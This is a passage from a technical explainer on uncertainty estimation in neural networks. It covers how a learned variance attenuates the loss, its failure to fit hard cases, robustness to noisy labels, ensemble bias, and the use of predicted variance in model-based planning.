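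Even for a single model, one can infer little about individual images from averages over a whole data set. The full Make3D model's average epistemic variance was only 1.75 times as high indoors as on familiar scenes, so the variance could have been higher for many familiar pixels than for many unfamiliar ones. Error figures for NYUv2 are also missing, so nobody can tell whether uncertainty rose enough to match the rise in error.

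### Either estimate ranks the pixels in much the same way

Kendall and Gal next tested whether uncertain pixels were more often wrong. They sorted the test pixels by uncertainty, discarded those above a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy improved steadily as they discarded more pixels. The aleatoric and epistemic versions produced very similar accuracy curves on both CamVid and Make3D.

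Kendall and Gal suggested that when a model has only one kind of uncertainty, that kind tends to compensate for the missing one. This is expected for the variance output, because the residuals it learns from include the model's own mistakes. Another explanation is that the same pixels are subject to both kinds of uncertainty. For example, a distant cyclist occupies few pixels, which makes the label noisy, and cyclists are also rare in the training data.

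The two kinds of uncertainty look more distinct in the example images than in the curves. Aleatoric uncertainty was high at large distances, on reflective surfaces and along edges where one object hides another. Epistemic uncertainty was high for people in indoor scenes, who were rare in training, and for a footpath that the segmentation model missed. But Kendall also reports that dropout uncertainty in SegNet, an earlier segmentation network, was high at object boundaries and for distant or partly hidden objects, much the same places where the later models' variance output was high. Dropout uncertainty was also high for classes that look alike, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

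A common check on a predicted variance is whether high values accompany large errors. Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would pass this check, so it cannot show which kind the variance measures.

Ranking also does not depend on the size of the estimates. To assess size, Kendall reports calibration errors, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On CamVid the error was 0.0050 for the baseline, 0.0027 for the aleatoric version and 0.0021 for both together. The epistemic version alone scored 0.0070, worse than the baseline, although the caption lists it among the improvements. On Make3D the epistemic version did better than the aleatoric one, with an error of 0.0036 compared with 0.031. An error of 0.031 corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 percentage points, so the variance output by itself was badly calibrated for depth.

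The depth table also suggests that the predicted variance was too small. An RMS error of 3.87 metres is a mean squared error of 15.0 square metres, but the aleatoric and epistemic variances of the full Make3D model add up to only 3.27. If the units match, the predicted variance was about a fifth of the mean squared error. If the aleatoric figure is instead an average error, the corresponding variance is roughly 0.47, which barely changes the sum. (The 3.87 is the error of the epistemic version in the accuracy table, while the combined model's was 4.08, so the two variances may come from separate networks.) A few very large errors could explain much of the shortfall, because the Laplace loss is less sensitive to them than a squared error is. Overfitting could also explain some of it.

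### When to use which kind

Kendall and Gal recommended modelling aleatoric uncertainty in real-time systems and when data are plentiful, because enough data remove epistemic uncertainty. They recommended modelling epistemic uncertainty when data sets are small and in safety-critical systems, which may face situations that were not in their training data.

Kendall and Gal based their first recommendation largely on accuracy. The variance output improved IoU on CamVid more than dropout sampling did, which they took as a sign that the data had already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. But a learned variance improves accuracy by changing how much each training point counts, so the gain does not measure how much uncertainty of either kind remains. On Make3D, the epistemic variance was still more than five times the aleatoric variance when the network was trained on all the data.

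A large data set can also contain few examples of important categories. The reviewer who had asked about the aleatoric figures also noted that models may do worse on categories with few examples. Kendall's analysis of SegNet supports this concern, since it found much higher dropout uncertainty for rare CamVid classes, such as cyclists and signs, than for common ones. An average over all pixels would mostly reflect the common classes.

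Another reviewer objected that the experiments left out the error that arises because training rarely finds the weights that minimize the loss. The reviewer thought this could be a dominant source of error, especially in a car that learns while driving. It would count as epistemic under the definitions used here, since better training could reduce it, but dropout masks applied to one trained network do not measure it directly.

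The case for epistemic uncertainty in safety-critical systems is stronger, because the epistemic estimates rose on unfamiliar images in both tasks. The main drawback was the time needed to compute them. The DenseNet took 150 milliseconds to process a 640 × 480 image on a graphics card of the time, and predicting the variance added almost nothing to that. Networks with dropout only in their last few layers can compute the earlier layers once and rerun only the rest for each sample. DenseNet has dropout throughout, so the whole network has to run again for every sample, and 50 samples often made it 50 times slower. At that rate one image takes 7.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 100 metres. Kendall and Gal left estimating epistemic uncertainty in real time to future research.

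## How does a learned variance let a network ignore outliers?

Kendall and Gal found that most of their networks became slightly more accurate with a variance output. They attributed this to loss attenuation, which means that points with high predicted variance have less influence on training.

### How strongly one point pulls on the mean

Write r for the residual y − μ̂ and v for the predicted variance σ̂². The Gaussian NLL for one point is then r²/(2v) + ½ log v, and its slopes with respect to the two outputs are

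∂L/∂μ̂ = −r/v

∂L/∂v = (v − r²)/(2v²)

Training moves each output in the direction that lowers the loss, so the mean moves towards the target. The size of the slope, r/v, measures how strongly the point pulls on the mean. The variance rises if it is below r² and falls if it is above, so the best variance for a fixed residual is r². *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) points out that training on squared error amounts to fixing the variance at 1 everywhere, which makes the pull equal to r.

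| Residual | Predicted variance | Squared-residual term | Log term | Loss | Pull on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.80 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 0.01 |

With a variance of 1, an outlier with a residual of 10 pulls on the predicted mean ten times as hard as an ordinary point with a residual of 1. If the network raises the variance for the outlier to 100, the outlier pulls only a tenth as hard as the ordinary point, and the outlier's loss falls from 50 to 2.8.

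The log term makes this discount costly but not prohibitive. The outlier's loss is still more than five times that of the ordinary point, so the network would do better to predict its target correctly if it could. Raising the variance where it isn't needed also has a price, since an ordinary point with a variance of 100 has a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.5. But the saving on one outlier is so large that it would pay for about 26 ordinary points to have the same inflated variance. (If those 27 points had to share a variance, the best value would be 4.7, the average of their squared residuals.)

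When the variance fully adapts to each residual, v equals r², so the loss becomes ½ + log r and the pull becomes 1/r. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour, 2023) derives this result for both regression and classification. A point then pulls less the further it lies from the prediction, whereas under squared error it pulls more. Doubling a residual from 10 to 20 adds only 0.69 to the loss, compared with 150 if the variance stayed at 1.

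The same formula gives very small residuals a very strong pull. The pull is 100 at a residual of 0.01, so the points that the network already fits best would dominate training. Englesson and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum variance of λ². The pull then grows with the residual as usual up to λ and shrinks beyond that.

None of these formulas depends on why a residual is large, so a network also discounts points that it has simply not learned yet.

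### The case for calling this a benefit

Kendall and Gal compared loss attenuation to robust regression, a family of statistical methods that limit the influence of outliers. These methods often require the user to choose in advance how large a residual must be before it counts for less. A network with a variance output learns from the data which inputs should count for less, and Kendall and Gal argued that it can therefore reduce the effect of wrong labels. They stressed that this weighting is "not an ad-hoc construction". If outcomes are normally distributed around the mean, with a variance that depends on the input, then the Gaussian NLL is the correct loss, and it includes the division of each squared residual by the variance.

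Statisticians have long used the same weights in weighted least squares, which multiplies each squared residual by a weight and sums the results. If the errors are independent and their variances are known, weights of one over the variance give the most precise estimate. Suppose two instruments measure the same distance, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the other with 0.5. The plain average of the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, which is worse than using the better instrument alone. Inverse-variance weights of 100 and 4 reduce the standard deviation to 0.098 metres.

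These weights are right only if the variances are correct. If someone mixed up the two instruments' variances, the noisier reading would get 96% of the weight, and the result would have a standard deviation of 0.48 metres, nearly twice that of the plain average. In most machine-learning problems, nobody knows the variances beforehand. As *Near Optimal Heteroscedastic Regression with Symbiotic Learning* (2023) notes, the quality of each data point must also be learned from the data, and a network's estimate of it includes the network's own errors.

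Other researchers have also claimed robustness. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021) describes the weighting as protection against noisy labels. *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) credits a learned variance with reducing the harm from outliers, and reports that it often improves test errors on standard regression data sets. Those improvements are only limited evidence of robustness to outliers, because a learned variance could improve accuracy on data without outliers just by giving noisy regions less weight.

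### What a network can ignore

The variance is a function of the input, so raising it reduces the weight of every training point at that input, whether the target is right or wrong. Suppose ten training points share the same input, and nine have a target of 0 and one has a target of 10. The network can output only one mean and one variance for all ten. The loss is lowest when the mean is 1, the unweighted average of the targets, and the variance is 9.

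The outlier still has its full influence. Its residual is 9, so it pulls the mean upwards with a strength of 9/9 = 1. The other nine points each pull downwards with a strength of 1/9, which exactly balances it. The variance cancels out because it divides all ten pulls equally. A network that predicted 0, the value a person would probably choose, would need a variance of 10 and would have an average loss of 1.65, compared with 1.60 at the plain average.

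The discount therefore affects only the balance between different inputs. Seitzer and colleagues show that, for the mean, dividing by the variance is equivalent to training on squared error with resampled data, where each point's probability is proportional to one over its predicted variance. A point with a predicted variance of 100 appears a hundredth as often as a point with a variance of 1. The balance matters because a network uses the same weights for many inputs and cannot fit all of them independently.

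For example, suppose a model applies the same correction to every reading from a depth sensor. Half the readings come from matt surfaces and suggest a correction of 0 metres on average. The other half come from shiny surfaces and suggest 3 metres. Minimising squared error gives a correction of 1.5 metres. If the model also predicts a variance of 1 for matt surfaces and 100 for shiny ones, the correction falls to 0.03 metres, so the unreliable readings barely affect the correction applied to the reliable ones.

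A single wrong label can lose its influence in this way only if the network can distinguish its input from the others. Even then, memorizing the label gives a lower loss than discounting it. Suppose the wrong target of 10 belongs to an input that no other example shares, and the true value there is 0. If the network predicts 0 with a variance of 100, the loss is 2.80. If it memorizes the wrong target and predicts 10 with a variance of 0.01, the loss is −2.30. Training can therefore lead to discounting only when fitting the wrong target is harder than raising the variance.

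That is most plausible when the inputs show that a label is unreliable but not whether it is too high or too low. If the sensor reads 10 metres too far on half the shiny surfaces and 10 metres too near on the other half, the network can predict the correct mean with a variance of 100. If it always reads 10 metres too far, the network will learn to add 10 metres to shiny surfaces, and it will predict a low variance because the labels are consistent.

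A model needs a separate variance for each label to discount individual points reliably. *Detecting Label Noise via Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (2021) uses a Gaussian process with such variances and identifies corrupted labels from their estimated noise. In the example with ten targets, giving each point its own variance, with a minimum of 1, would move the fitted mean from 1 to about 0.01. However, these variances are defined only for training labels, so they can't be reported with predictions for new inputs.

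### Regression with planted outliers

Kendall and Gal inferred robustness from better accuracy on standard benchmarks and did not test it by corrupting labels. They also trained their depth networks with a Laplace loss, which is itself robust to outliers. For the ten targets above, this loss is lowest at the median, 0, whether or not the network learns a variance. Their depth results therefore can't show how much of any robustness came from the learned variance.

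Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, planted outliers in training data. They generated points from a sine curve with noise that increased from left to right, then either replaced some points with outliers or added outliers to the set, up to half the original number of points. They trained small networks with four layers of 100 units and looked for the share of outliers at which each method's output became badly wrong.

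The predicted values from the network trained on the Gaussian NLL, and from an ensemble of such networks, broke down at 10% outliers. The proportion was the same in the example with ten targets, probably for the same reason, since outliers on a one-dimensional curve are likely to have correct points nearby. A network trained on the Laplace loss gave the best predictions and uncertainty estimates of the methods tested.

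Nair and colleagues also tested depth estimation on about 27,000 indoor image pairs from NYUv2. They added simulated Kinect depth-camera errors to the training labels and evaluated the networks on clean labels. They scored each network's predicted range by its width, with a penalty for outcomes outside it. They compared three losses on this task, and the score worsened most with the Gaussian NLL and changed least with the Laplace loss. Real depth sensors often fail at visible features such as edges and shiny surfaces, so a network could in principle learn where to expect errors, but the Gaussian network's uncertainty estimates still got worse.

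These results count against the strong claim that a Gaussian network learns to ignore outliers. They don't show whether its learned variance helped at all, because Nair and colleagues did not include a network trained on plain squared error. (Some losses aim specifically at contaminated data, such as the one in *Robustness Against Outliers For Deep Neural Networks By Gradient Conjugate Priors* (2019).)

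The missing comparison is still hard to find. Guo, Wang and Yi (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels*, describe noisy labels as less studied in regression than in classification. They tested 11 existing methods, none of which learns a variance with the Gaussian NLL. In one task, networks estimated people's ages from photographs after training on labels with normally distributed errors added. At the highest of three noise levels, a network trained on squared error missed by 10.25 years on average, and SuperLoss, which reduces the weight of individual examples with large losses, missed by 8.23 years.

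This improvement shows that discounting suspicious labels can help regression considerably. But SuperLoss can discount one photograph without discounting similar ones, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a variance the network predicts from the photograph. The benefit also depended on the error measure. At the lowest noise level, SuperLoss had the smaller average error (7.69 years compared with 8.13) but a slightly larger RMS error (11.43 compared with 11.20).

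### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) tested Kendall and Gal's classifier more directly in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They left the labels of four classes untouched and flipped labels in the other six at rates rising from 10% to 60%, or 21% of all labels on average. Because the rate depends on the class of the object in the picture, a network can learn from the picture how unreliable its label is.

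Collier and colleagues modified Kendall and Gal's method by dividing the noisy logits by a constant called the temperature before the softmax. Kendall and Gal's version is the special case where the temperature is 1, and the best value on CIFAR-10 was 3. On test images with correct labels, the modified version scored 85.9% and Kendall and Gal's scored 85.3%. The modified version also did significantly better than a classifier that assumed the same noise for every input. But MentorNet, which uses a second network to weight individual examples, reached 85.8% without modelling label noise in this way. MentorNet was much worse at assigning probabilities to the noisy test labels, which suggests that the main advantage of a learned variance here was that it described the noise better.

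Englesson and colleagues ran a harder test. In one condition they replaced a share of the labels with random classes. In the other they changed labels to a particular and often similar class, such as deer to horse. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five runs. Generalized cross-entropy is a robust loss that doesn't learn a variance.

| Corrupted training labels | Ordinary classifier | Kendall and Gal | Englesson and colleagues | Generalized cross-entropy |
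|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| 20%, random class | 73.5 | 74.7 | 86.1 | 87.6 |
| 40%, random class | 56.6 | 58.5 | 81.4 | 84.7 |
| 60%, random class | 39.4 | 39.5 | 76.1 | 64.3 |
| 20%, particular class | 81.4 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| 40%, particular class | 71.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 | 72.9 |

Kendall and Gal's classifier was barely more robust than an ordinary one. Its largest gain in the table was 1.9 points, about the same as the variation between runs. When 40% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were random, it scored 70.3% and the ordinary classifier scored 70.7%.

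This classifier averages its predicted probabilities over noisy logits, which helps to explain the result. As long as the mean logits favour another class, the average probability of the given label stays below one half, however much noise the network adds. A wrong label that the network does not fit therefore always has a loss above 0.69, while memorizing the label brings the loss close to zero.

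Englesson and colleagues' own method is closer to the regression loss. It smooths each label slightly so that its logits are finite, converts it into a target vector of logits, and applies a multivariate form of the Gaussian NLL. A badly fitted label's influence shrinks with its distance from the prediction, as in the formula 1/r. To test whether the learned variance was responsible for the method's robustness, they trained a network with a fixed variance on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels changed to a particular class. It fitted more of the wrong labels than the network with a learned variance. This is the best evidence among these experiments that loss attenuation can protect a network, although it comes from a classifier and the method's settings need tuning. For example, the network overfits the noise if the target logits are too small.

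Englesson and colleagues' method had less of an advantage over robust methods when the label errors were natural. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, whose labels come from human annotators, the ordinary classifier scored 59.0%, Kendall and Gal's 58.9%, Englesson and colleagues' 74.3%, and generalized cross-entropy 77.5%. On Clothing1M, which also has natural label errors, all four scored between 70.9% and 72.0%.

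Englesson and colleagues' method also works when the wrong labels are random, even though nothing in a picture then shows that its label is wrong. Almost every training picture is unique, unlike the ten targets that share one input, so a large network can memorize which pictures have labels that don't fit and raise the variance for those alone. Englesson and colleagues write that their network has to rely on memorization in this case, and they think this may be why it performs worse than generalized cross-entropy on random labels at the lower noise rates.

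A variance that the network has memorized in this way gives no information about the labels of new pictures. Englesson and colleagues don't need that information, because they predict from the mean logits alone and can discard the variance output after training.

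## When does high predicted variance mean the model failed to learn?

A network can discount a label by raising its predicted variance, whether the label is wrong or is correct but the network has not learned to predict it. The user sees a large variance in both cases. A short derivation shows how the two causes combine.

### Noise plus squared error

Take one input x and hold the predicted mean at μ̂(x). The residual is the outcome's deviation from the true mean plus the error of the predicted mean:

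y − μ̂ = (y − μ) + (μ − μ̂)

Squaring the right side gives (y − μ)² + 2(y − μ)(μ − μ̂) + (μ − μ̂)². Over many outcomes at x, the first term averages σ²(x), by the definition of the noise variance. The middle term averages zero, because deviations from the true mean cancel out. The last term is the same for every outcome. If S is the total, the expected loss for a predicted variance v is

S/(2v) + ½ log v

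Its slope is (v − S)/(2v²), which is zero only at v = S. The variance that minimizes the expected loss is therefore

σ̂²(x) = σ²(x) + (μ(x) − μ̂(x))²

At this minimum the expected loss is ½ + ½ log S, so it depends on the noise and the error only through their sum. Suppose one network predicts the mean correctly on data with a noise variance of 1, and another predicts a mean that is off by 1 on data with no noise. Both will predict a variance of 1 and have the same loss.

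Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derived this result for a single variance shared by all inputs, where the excess is the mean squared error of the predictions, and extended it to variances that depend on the input. They also pointed out that earlier papers claiming to separate the two uncertainties had mostly reported prediction accuracy and had not compared the estimated noise with the true noise. (The main text of *Position* prints the formula with the observed target where the true mean belongs, which would count the noise twice. Its appendix has the correct form.)

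The derivation holds the predicted mean fixed, but training can also move it closer to the truth, which lowers the loss. With enough data, a flexible network and successful training, the mean's squared error should shrink towards zero, leaving only the noise in the predicted variance. High predicted variance indicates a failure to learn when something has kept that error from shrinking.

### A sine curve that training did not fit

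Seitzer and colleagues showed that the Gaussian NLL itself can stop a network from learning a pattern it is able to fit. They took 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 12, computed targets from 0.4 sin(2πx), a wave with 12 full cycles over that range, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their network had two hidden layers of 128 units, which is ample for this curve. Trained with squared error, it reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian NLL it still fitted the wave badly after ten million.

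They repeated the experiment with other random starting weights and other optimizers (the rules that turn slopes into weight changes). No configuration brought the RMS error below 0.1, although 0.01 was achievable. A network that fitted seven eighths of the wave perfectly and drew a flat line through the rest would have an RMS error of 0.1. Larger networks and higher learning rates tended to help, but most settings still failed.

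Where the prediction is a flat line, the identity gives the variance the network should output. The average square of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude, so the squared error averages 0.4²/2 = 0.08. Adding the noise variance of 0.0001 gives 0.0801, about 800 times the true noise. Someone who read this as aleatoric uncertainty would conclude that no model could predict the outcome to better than about 0.28, but the same network trained on squared error predicts it to within about 0.01.

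A calibration check would only weakly indicate the problem. Half of the outcomes fall within one predicted standard deviation of the flat line and all of them within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for a normal distribution, so the two-deviation range would look merely wider than necessary.

### How the loss keeps a bad fit in place

The true curve has a much lower Gaussian NLL than the flat line. Without the constant, the average loss per point is −4.11 for the true curve and −0.76 for the flat line. The difficulty is reaching the true curve by small steps.

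Seitzer and colleagues found that the network first learns roughly the best straight line, which is almost flat over the wave's 12 cycles, while its variance grows to match the residuals. This state is locally stable because the errors above and below the line balance, so no small change to the line helps much. Once something breaks the symmetry, such as the random choice of points in each update, the network begins to fit the wave very slowly from the left end.

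At this point the loss starts to hinder fitting the rest of the curve. Where the fit improves, the residuals shrink, so the predicted variance falls and those points gain weight. Points that are still poorly fit lose relative weight, so the network learns little about them and their predicted variance stays high.

The pull on the mean, which is the residual divided by the variance, is much stronger on the part the network has already fitted. On the flat part, a typical residual of 0.28 and a variance of 0.08 give a pull of about 3.5. On the fitted part, a residual of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001 give a pull of 100, even though that residual is only noise. Under squared error, the pulls would be 0.28 and 0.01, so the flat part, which still needs fitting, would get the stronger pull.

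Seitzer and colleagues expressed this imbalance as equivalent sampling probabilities. With 1,000 equally weighted points, each has a probability of 10⁻³. During training, they saw this fall to about 10⁻⁵ in the badly fitted region. A little progress elsewhere is enough to cause such a drop. If only a tenth of the points reach the noise level and the others keep a variance of 0.08, the probability of each of the others falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 100 points per update, each of these should appear in one update in ten, but it has the influence of a point that appears in about one in a thousand.

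Seitzer and colleagues also suspect that the network's features contribute to the problem. These features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the network combines into the final curve, and early in training they are nearly linear in the input. In the example, they became more varied where the network later fitted well and stayed nearly linear where it remained stuck. This correlation in a single example supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

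The loop is strongest when the noise is small compared with the errors of a poor fit. On another test curve, x·sin(x) with noise that grows with x, the network learned the mean under every loss they tried. A flat prediction there would raise the variance only six or seven times above the noise, compared with 800 times in the first example. (The second curve also has fewer than two cycles, which makes it easier for other reasons.)

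Stirn and colleagues observed the same failure at a single point. They drew nearly all of their 500 training points from inputs between 2.5 and 7.5, and placed one isolated point at 0.5 and another at 9.5. A network trained to predict only the mean fitted both isolated points. A network that also predicted the variance, trained on the Gaussian NLL, made a large error at 9.5 and quickly raised the variance there, which almost eliminated the point's influence. The mean-only network's fit shows that the other network had the capacity to fit the point.

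Stirn and colleagues' results on standard regression data sets mostly agree with the idea that low noise makes the problem worse. They scaled the targets to a variance of 1 and measured RMS error on held-out data. On a naval propulsion data set, the error was 0.025 with squared error as the loss and 0.533 with the Gaussian NLL. On a yacht hydrodynamics data set, the errors were 0.023 and 0.657. Red wine ratings are much harder to predict, and both losses gave 0.769. But the two losses also did equally well on a carbon nanotube data set where an error of 0.049 was possible, so low noise does not always make the Gaussian NLL do worse than squared error.

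A flat learning curve is poor evidence that only noise remains. Seitzer and colleagues note that the average error can look flat while the network is still improving its predictions for points it already predicts very well. Those improvements are too small to change the average, and the errors that dominate the average receive almost no weight in training.

### What the network ignored in a physical simulation

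Seitzer and colleagues then turned to a more practical task, ObjectSlide, in which a simulated agent moves along a line and pushes an object towards a target. Given the positions and velocities of the agent and the object, and the agent's movement command, the network predicts how far the object will move in the next step. They collected 180,000 steps from an agent that moved at random and used a third of them for training.

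The residual sizes formed one broad cluster with squared error but several with the Gaussian NLL, which gave very accurate predictions for easy steps and a long tail of large errors. In effect, the network predicted high variance for the steps in the tail instead of learning to predict them accurately. The researchers found that these steps were the most important ones to model correctly, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. Presumably these included contacts between agent and object, which the agent needs to control the object.

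With the best settings for each loss, the RMS error on ObjectSlide was 0.0192 with the Gaussian NLL and 0.0068 with squared error. On a harder task, where a simulated robot arm picks up and moves an object, the errors were 0.00163 and 0.00103.

Seitzer and colleagues also used the robot-arm data to test more directly whether the ignored points were simply noisy. They took the squared residuals from a network trained on squared error and calculated the weight the Gaussian NLL would give each point if the predicted variance matched those residuals. The network trained on the Gaussian NLL gave many points far less weight than this and effectively never sampled some of them. Noise can't explain the difference, because it affects both networks equally.

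For depth estimation on indoor images from NYUv2, the Gaussian NLL gave an RMS error of 0.385 metres, only slightly worse than the 0.378 metres with squared error. Kendall and Gal had found a slight gain in accuracy on the same data set from learning the variance, though with a Laplace loss and a different network. Whether the failure occurs, and how large it is, therefore has to be measured on each task.

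Seitzer and colleagues do not claim that discounting is always wrong, since it makes sense to use less of the network's capacity where high variance comes from real noise. When high variance instead comes from difficult but predictable cases, discounting removes the data the network most needs. They leave the choice to the modeler because the loss contains no information about which cases matter.

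### What bias does to an ensemble's estimates

A network's mean can also stay wrong for reasons other than the loss. The predictions will be biased if data are sparse or if regularization (any part of training that favours simpler functions, such as a weight penalty or early stopping) smooths the curve too much. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue that this bias makes the aleatoric estimate too high and the epistemic estimate too low.

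The members of an ensemble share the bias, so their disagreement does not reflect it. But the bias still enlarges the residuals, so by the identity it raises the predicted variance, which the usual formula counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

Regularization strengthens the effect. It makes networks from different training runs disagree less, and it tends to increase their bias. The epistemic estimate can then fall and the aleatoric estimate rise, even though the noise in the outcomes hasn't changed.

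Their main example uses the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1, with a noise variance of x⁴. Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven cycles and the data have very little noise. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth but the data are noisy. Only about 18% of the inputs fall below 0.4, or about 18 points in a training set of 100. An ideal method would report high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and high aleatoric uncertainty above it.

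On the left, the deep ensemble gave nearly the opposite result. Its members smoothed over the rapid oscillations in much the same way, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, and their variance outputs counted the missed oscillations as noise. With 500 points the epistemic estimate fell further, but the ensemble still overestimated the noise on the left. The researchers suggest that the observations lie about symmetrically around the smoothed curve, so a systematic error looks like scatter. The same symmetry kept the fitted line flat in Seitzer and colleagues' example.

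The table gives averages over the test points for three methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a slow method that samples network weights from an approximation of the Bayesian posterior.

| Method | Training points | Epistemic variance | Average bias | Square of average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.022 |
| Deep ensemble | 500 | 0.004 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.036 |
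| Monte Carlo dropout | 500 | 0.008 | 0.119 | 0.014 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 100 | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.032 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 500 | 0.378 | 0.129 | 0.017 |

*Position* compares the bias directly with the epistemic variance, but variances are in squared units, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The average squared bias is at least as large as this figure. For the deep ensemble and dropout, the bias they left out was larger than the epistemic variance they reported.

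Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is an exception to the pattern, since its epistemic estimate was far larger than the squared bias. *Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This is reasonable for ensembles and dropout, but the paper's own results show that some methods can greatly overestimate reducible uncertainty.

The ensemble also missed much of the variance across training runs, because its members all train on the same data. To measure that variance, Jiménez and his co-authors drew 20 new data sets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 points per data set, the predictions had an average variance of 0.041, about six times the ensemble's 0.007. With 500 points, the average variance was 0.013, compared with 0.004 for the ensemble.

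The identity also leads to double counting in ensembles, even without bias. Suppose the true average distance is 13 metres, the noise variance is 0.25, and three networks predict 9, 10 and 11. If each variance output satisfies the identity, the three variances are 16.25, 9.25 and 4.25, which average 9.92. This average is the sum of the noise variance of 0.25, the squared bias of 9, and the networks' disagreement of 0.67. The aleatoric estimate therefore already includes the epistemic estimate of 0.67, and the formula for the total adds it again.

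*Position* reports the same problems on a real data set of New York taxi trips, but the evidence there is weaker. To get a reference value for the noise, the researchers trained five networks on all 1.2 million training trips and averaged their predicted variances. They then trained each method on 1% of the trips. The deep ensemble's average aleatoric estimate was 0.1222, barely above the reference of 0.1218, though the gap was larger for trips where the bias was high.

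The reference is also a predicted variance, so it includes any error that the five large-data networks share, and the test cannot detect that error. The epistemic comparison is more informative. The predictions of 500 networks trained on 100 separate subsets had an average variance of 0.0129, while the deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083.

### When a planner can use the confusion

A variance that includes the model's errors is a poor measure of noise, but it can be a good warning that the model is inaccurate. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) deliberately used it as one in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*. They studied agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with experience simulated by that model. If the model is wrong, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour from the simulated experience, so it should use the model only where it is accurate.

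They reason that a complicated function looks like a simple one with disturbances. For example, x + sin(x) is a straight line with a disturbance of sin(x). A network that can only fit a straight line should learn to predict high variance where sin(x) is far from zero. Several such networks may all fit the same line, so measuring their disagreement would not reveal the error.

They first tested this on 5,000 points from the curve x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with no noise, so the correct aleatoric variance was zero everywhere. A large network fitted the curve, and ensemble disagreement was low on the training range and high outside it, as it should be. Smaller networks could not fit the whole curve. Their learned variance followed the errors within the training range, but the uncertainty estimates from Monte Carlo dropout and three types of ensemble did not.

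The main experiment used Acrobot, a simulated hanging two-part arm that has to swing itself up. The baseline agent learned only from real experience, while another agent also used a learned model to look several steps ahead. The model could speed up learning if it had enough hidden units, but with only 4 or 16 it could severely damage learning.

Abbas and colleagues then gave the model a variance output and had the agent weight each simulated look-ahead by the variance accumulated along it. With their settings, a look-ahead with an accumulated variance of 0.1 counted about seven times as much as one with 0.3. With models of 4 and 16 hidden units, this agent matched the baseline's final performance and learned faster. It relied on shorter look-aheads when the model was smaller, which makes sense because smaller models made larger errors.

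Two controls help show why it worked. Training the model with the Gaussian NLL but using its predictions everywhere did not prevent the damage, so the improvement came from the weighting. Replacing the learned variance with ensemble disagreement worked about as well early in training, but performance collapsed later, presumably because the members had converged on similar wrong predictions. In an ensemble of 20 small networks, the learned variance became more correlated with the true squared error during training, while ensemble disagreement became less correlated with it. Their sum correlated better than either one throughout.

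This doesn't contradict *Position*. An agent deciding whether to trust a prediction needs the whole expected squared error, which the identity shows is the variance output's target. Someone deciding whether to collect more data or enlarge the network needs to know how much of the variance is model error, which the variance output doesn't separate from noise. In Acrobot, reading the variance as irreducible noise would have been completely wrong, because a larger network could fit the dynamics.

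Avoiding high-variance predictions can also be harmful, depending on the task. If an agent in ObjectSlide planned only where its model predicted low variance, it would probably avoid simulating the physical interactions it needs to understand to move the object.

### Separating error from noise

The most practical test is to train a second copy of the network on squared error and compare the two networks' residuals on held-out inputs where the first predicted high variance. If the second network's residuals are much smaller, the first failed to learn something it could have. If they are equally large, the cause may be noise or a limit that both networks share, as with the small models in Acrobot. A larger network or more data can help distinguish these cases.

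The signs of the residuals can also help show whether the model failed to learn. At any input, the residuals average to the error in the predicted mean, which is zero if the mean is correct. In the flat fit to Seitzer and colleagues' wave, each half-cycle contains about 42 points whose residuals nearly all have the same sign and have an average size of 0.25. Noise alone would usually give an average of about 0.0015. This check requires many points with similar inputs, so it works on a one-dimensional curve but is much harder with photographs.

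Zhang and colleagues try to remove the error automatically. They keep the trained mean fixed and estimate the noise in each training target, requiring these estimates to average zero. With a single noise level and a large data set, their variance estimate approaches the noise variance plus the variance of the model's error across inputs. This improves on the usual estimate only if the model's errors have a non-zero average. If a depth network overestimates every distance by 1 metre, the method removes the whole excess of 1. The errors of the flat sine fit already average zero, so this version would leave the excess of 0.08 unchanged. For noise that varies with the input, they divide the data into segments and apply the constraint within each.

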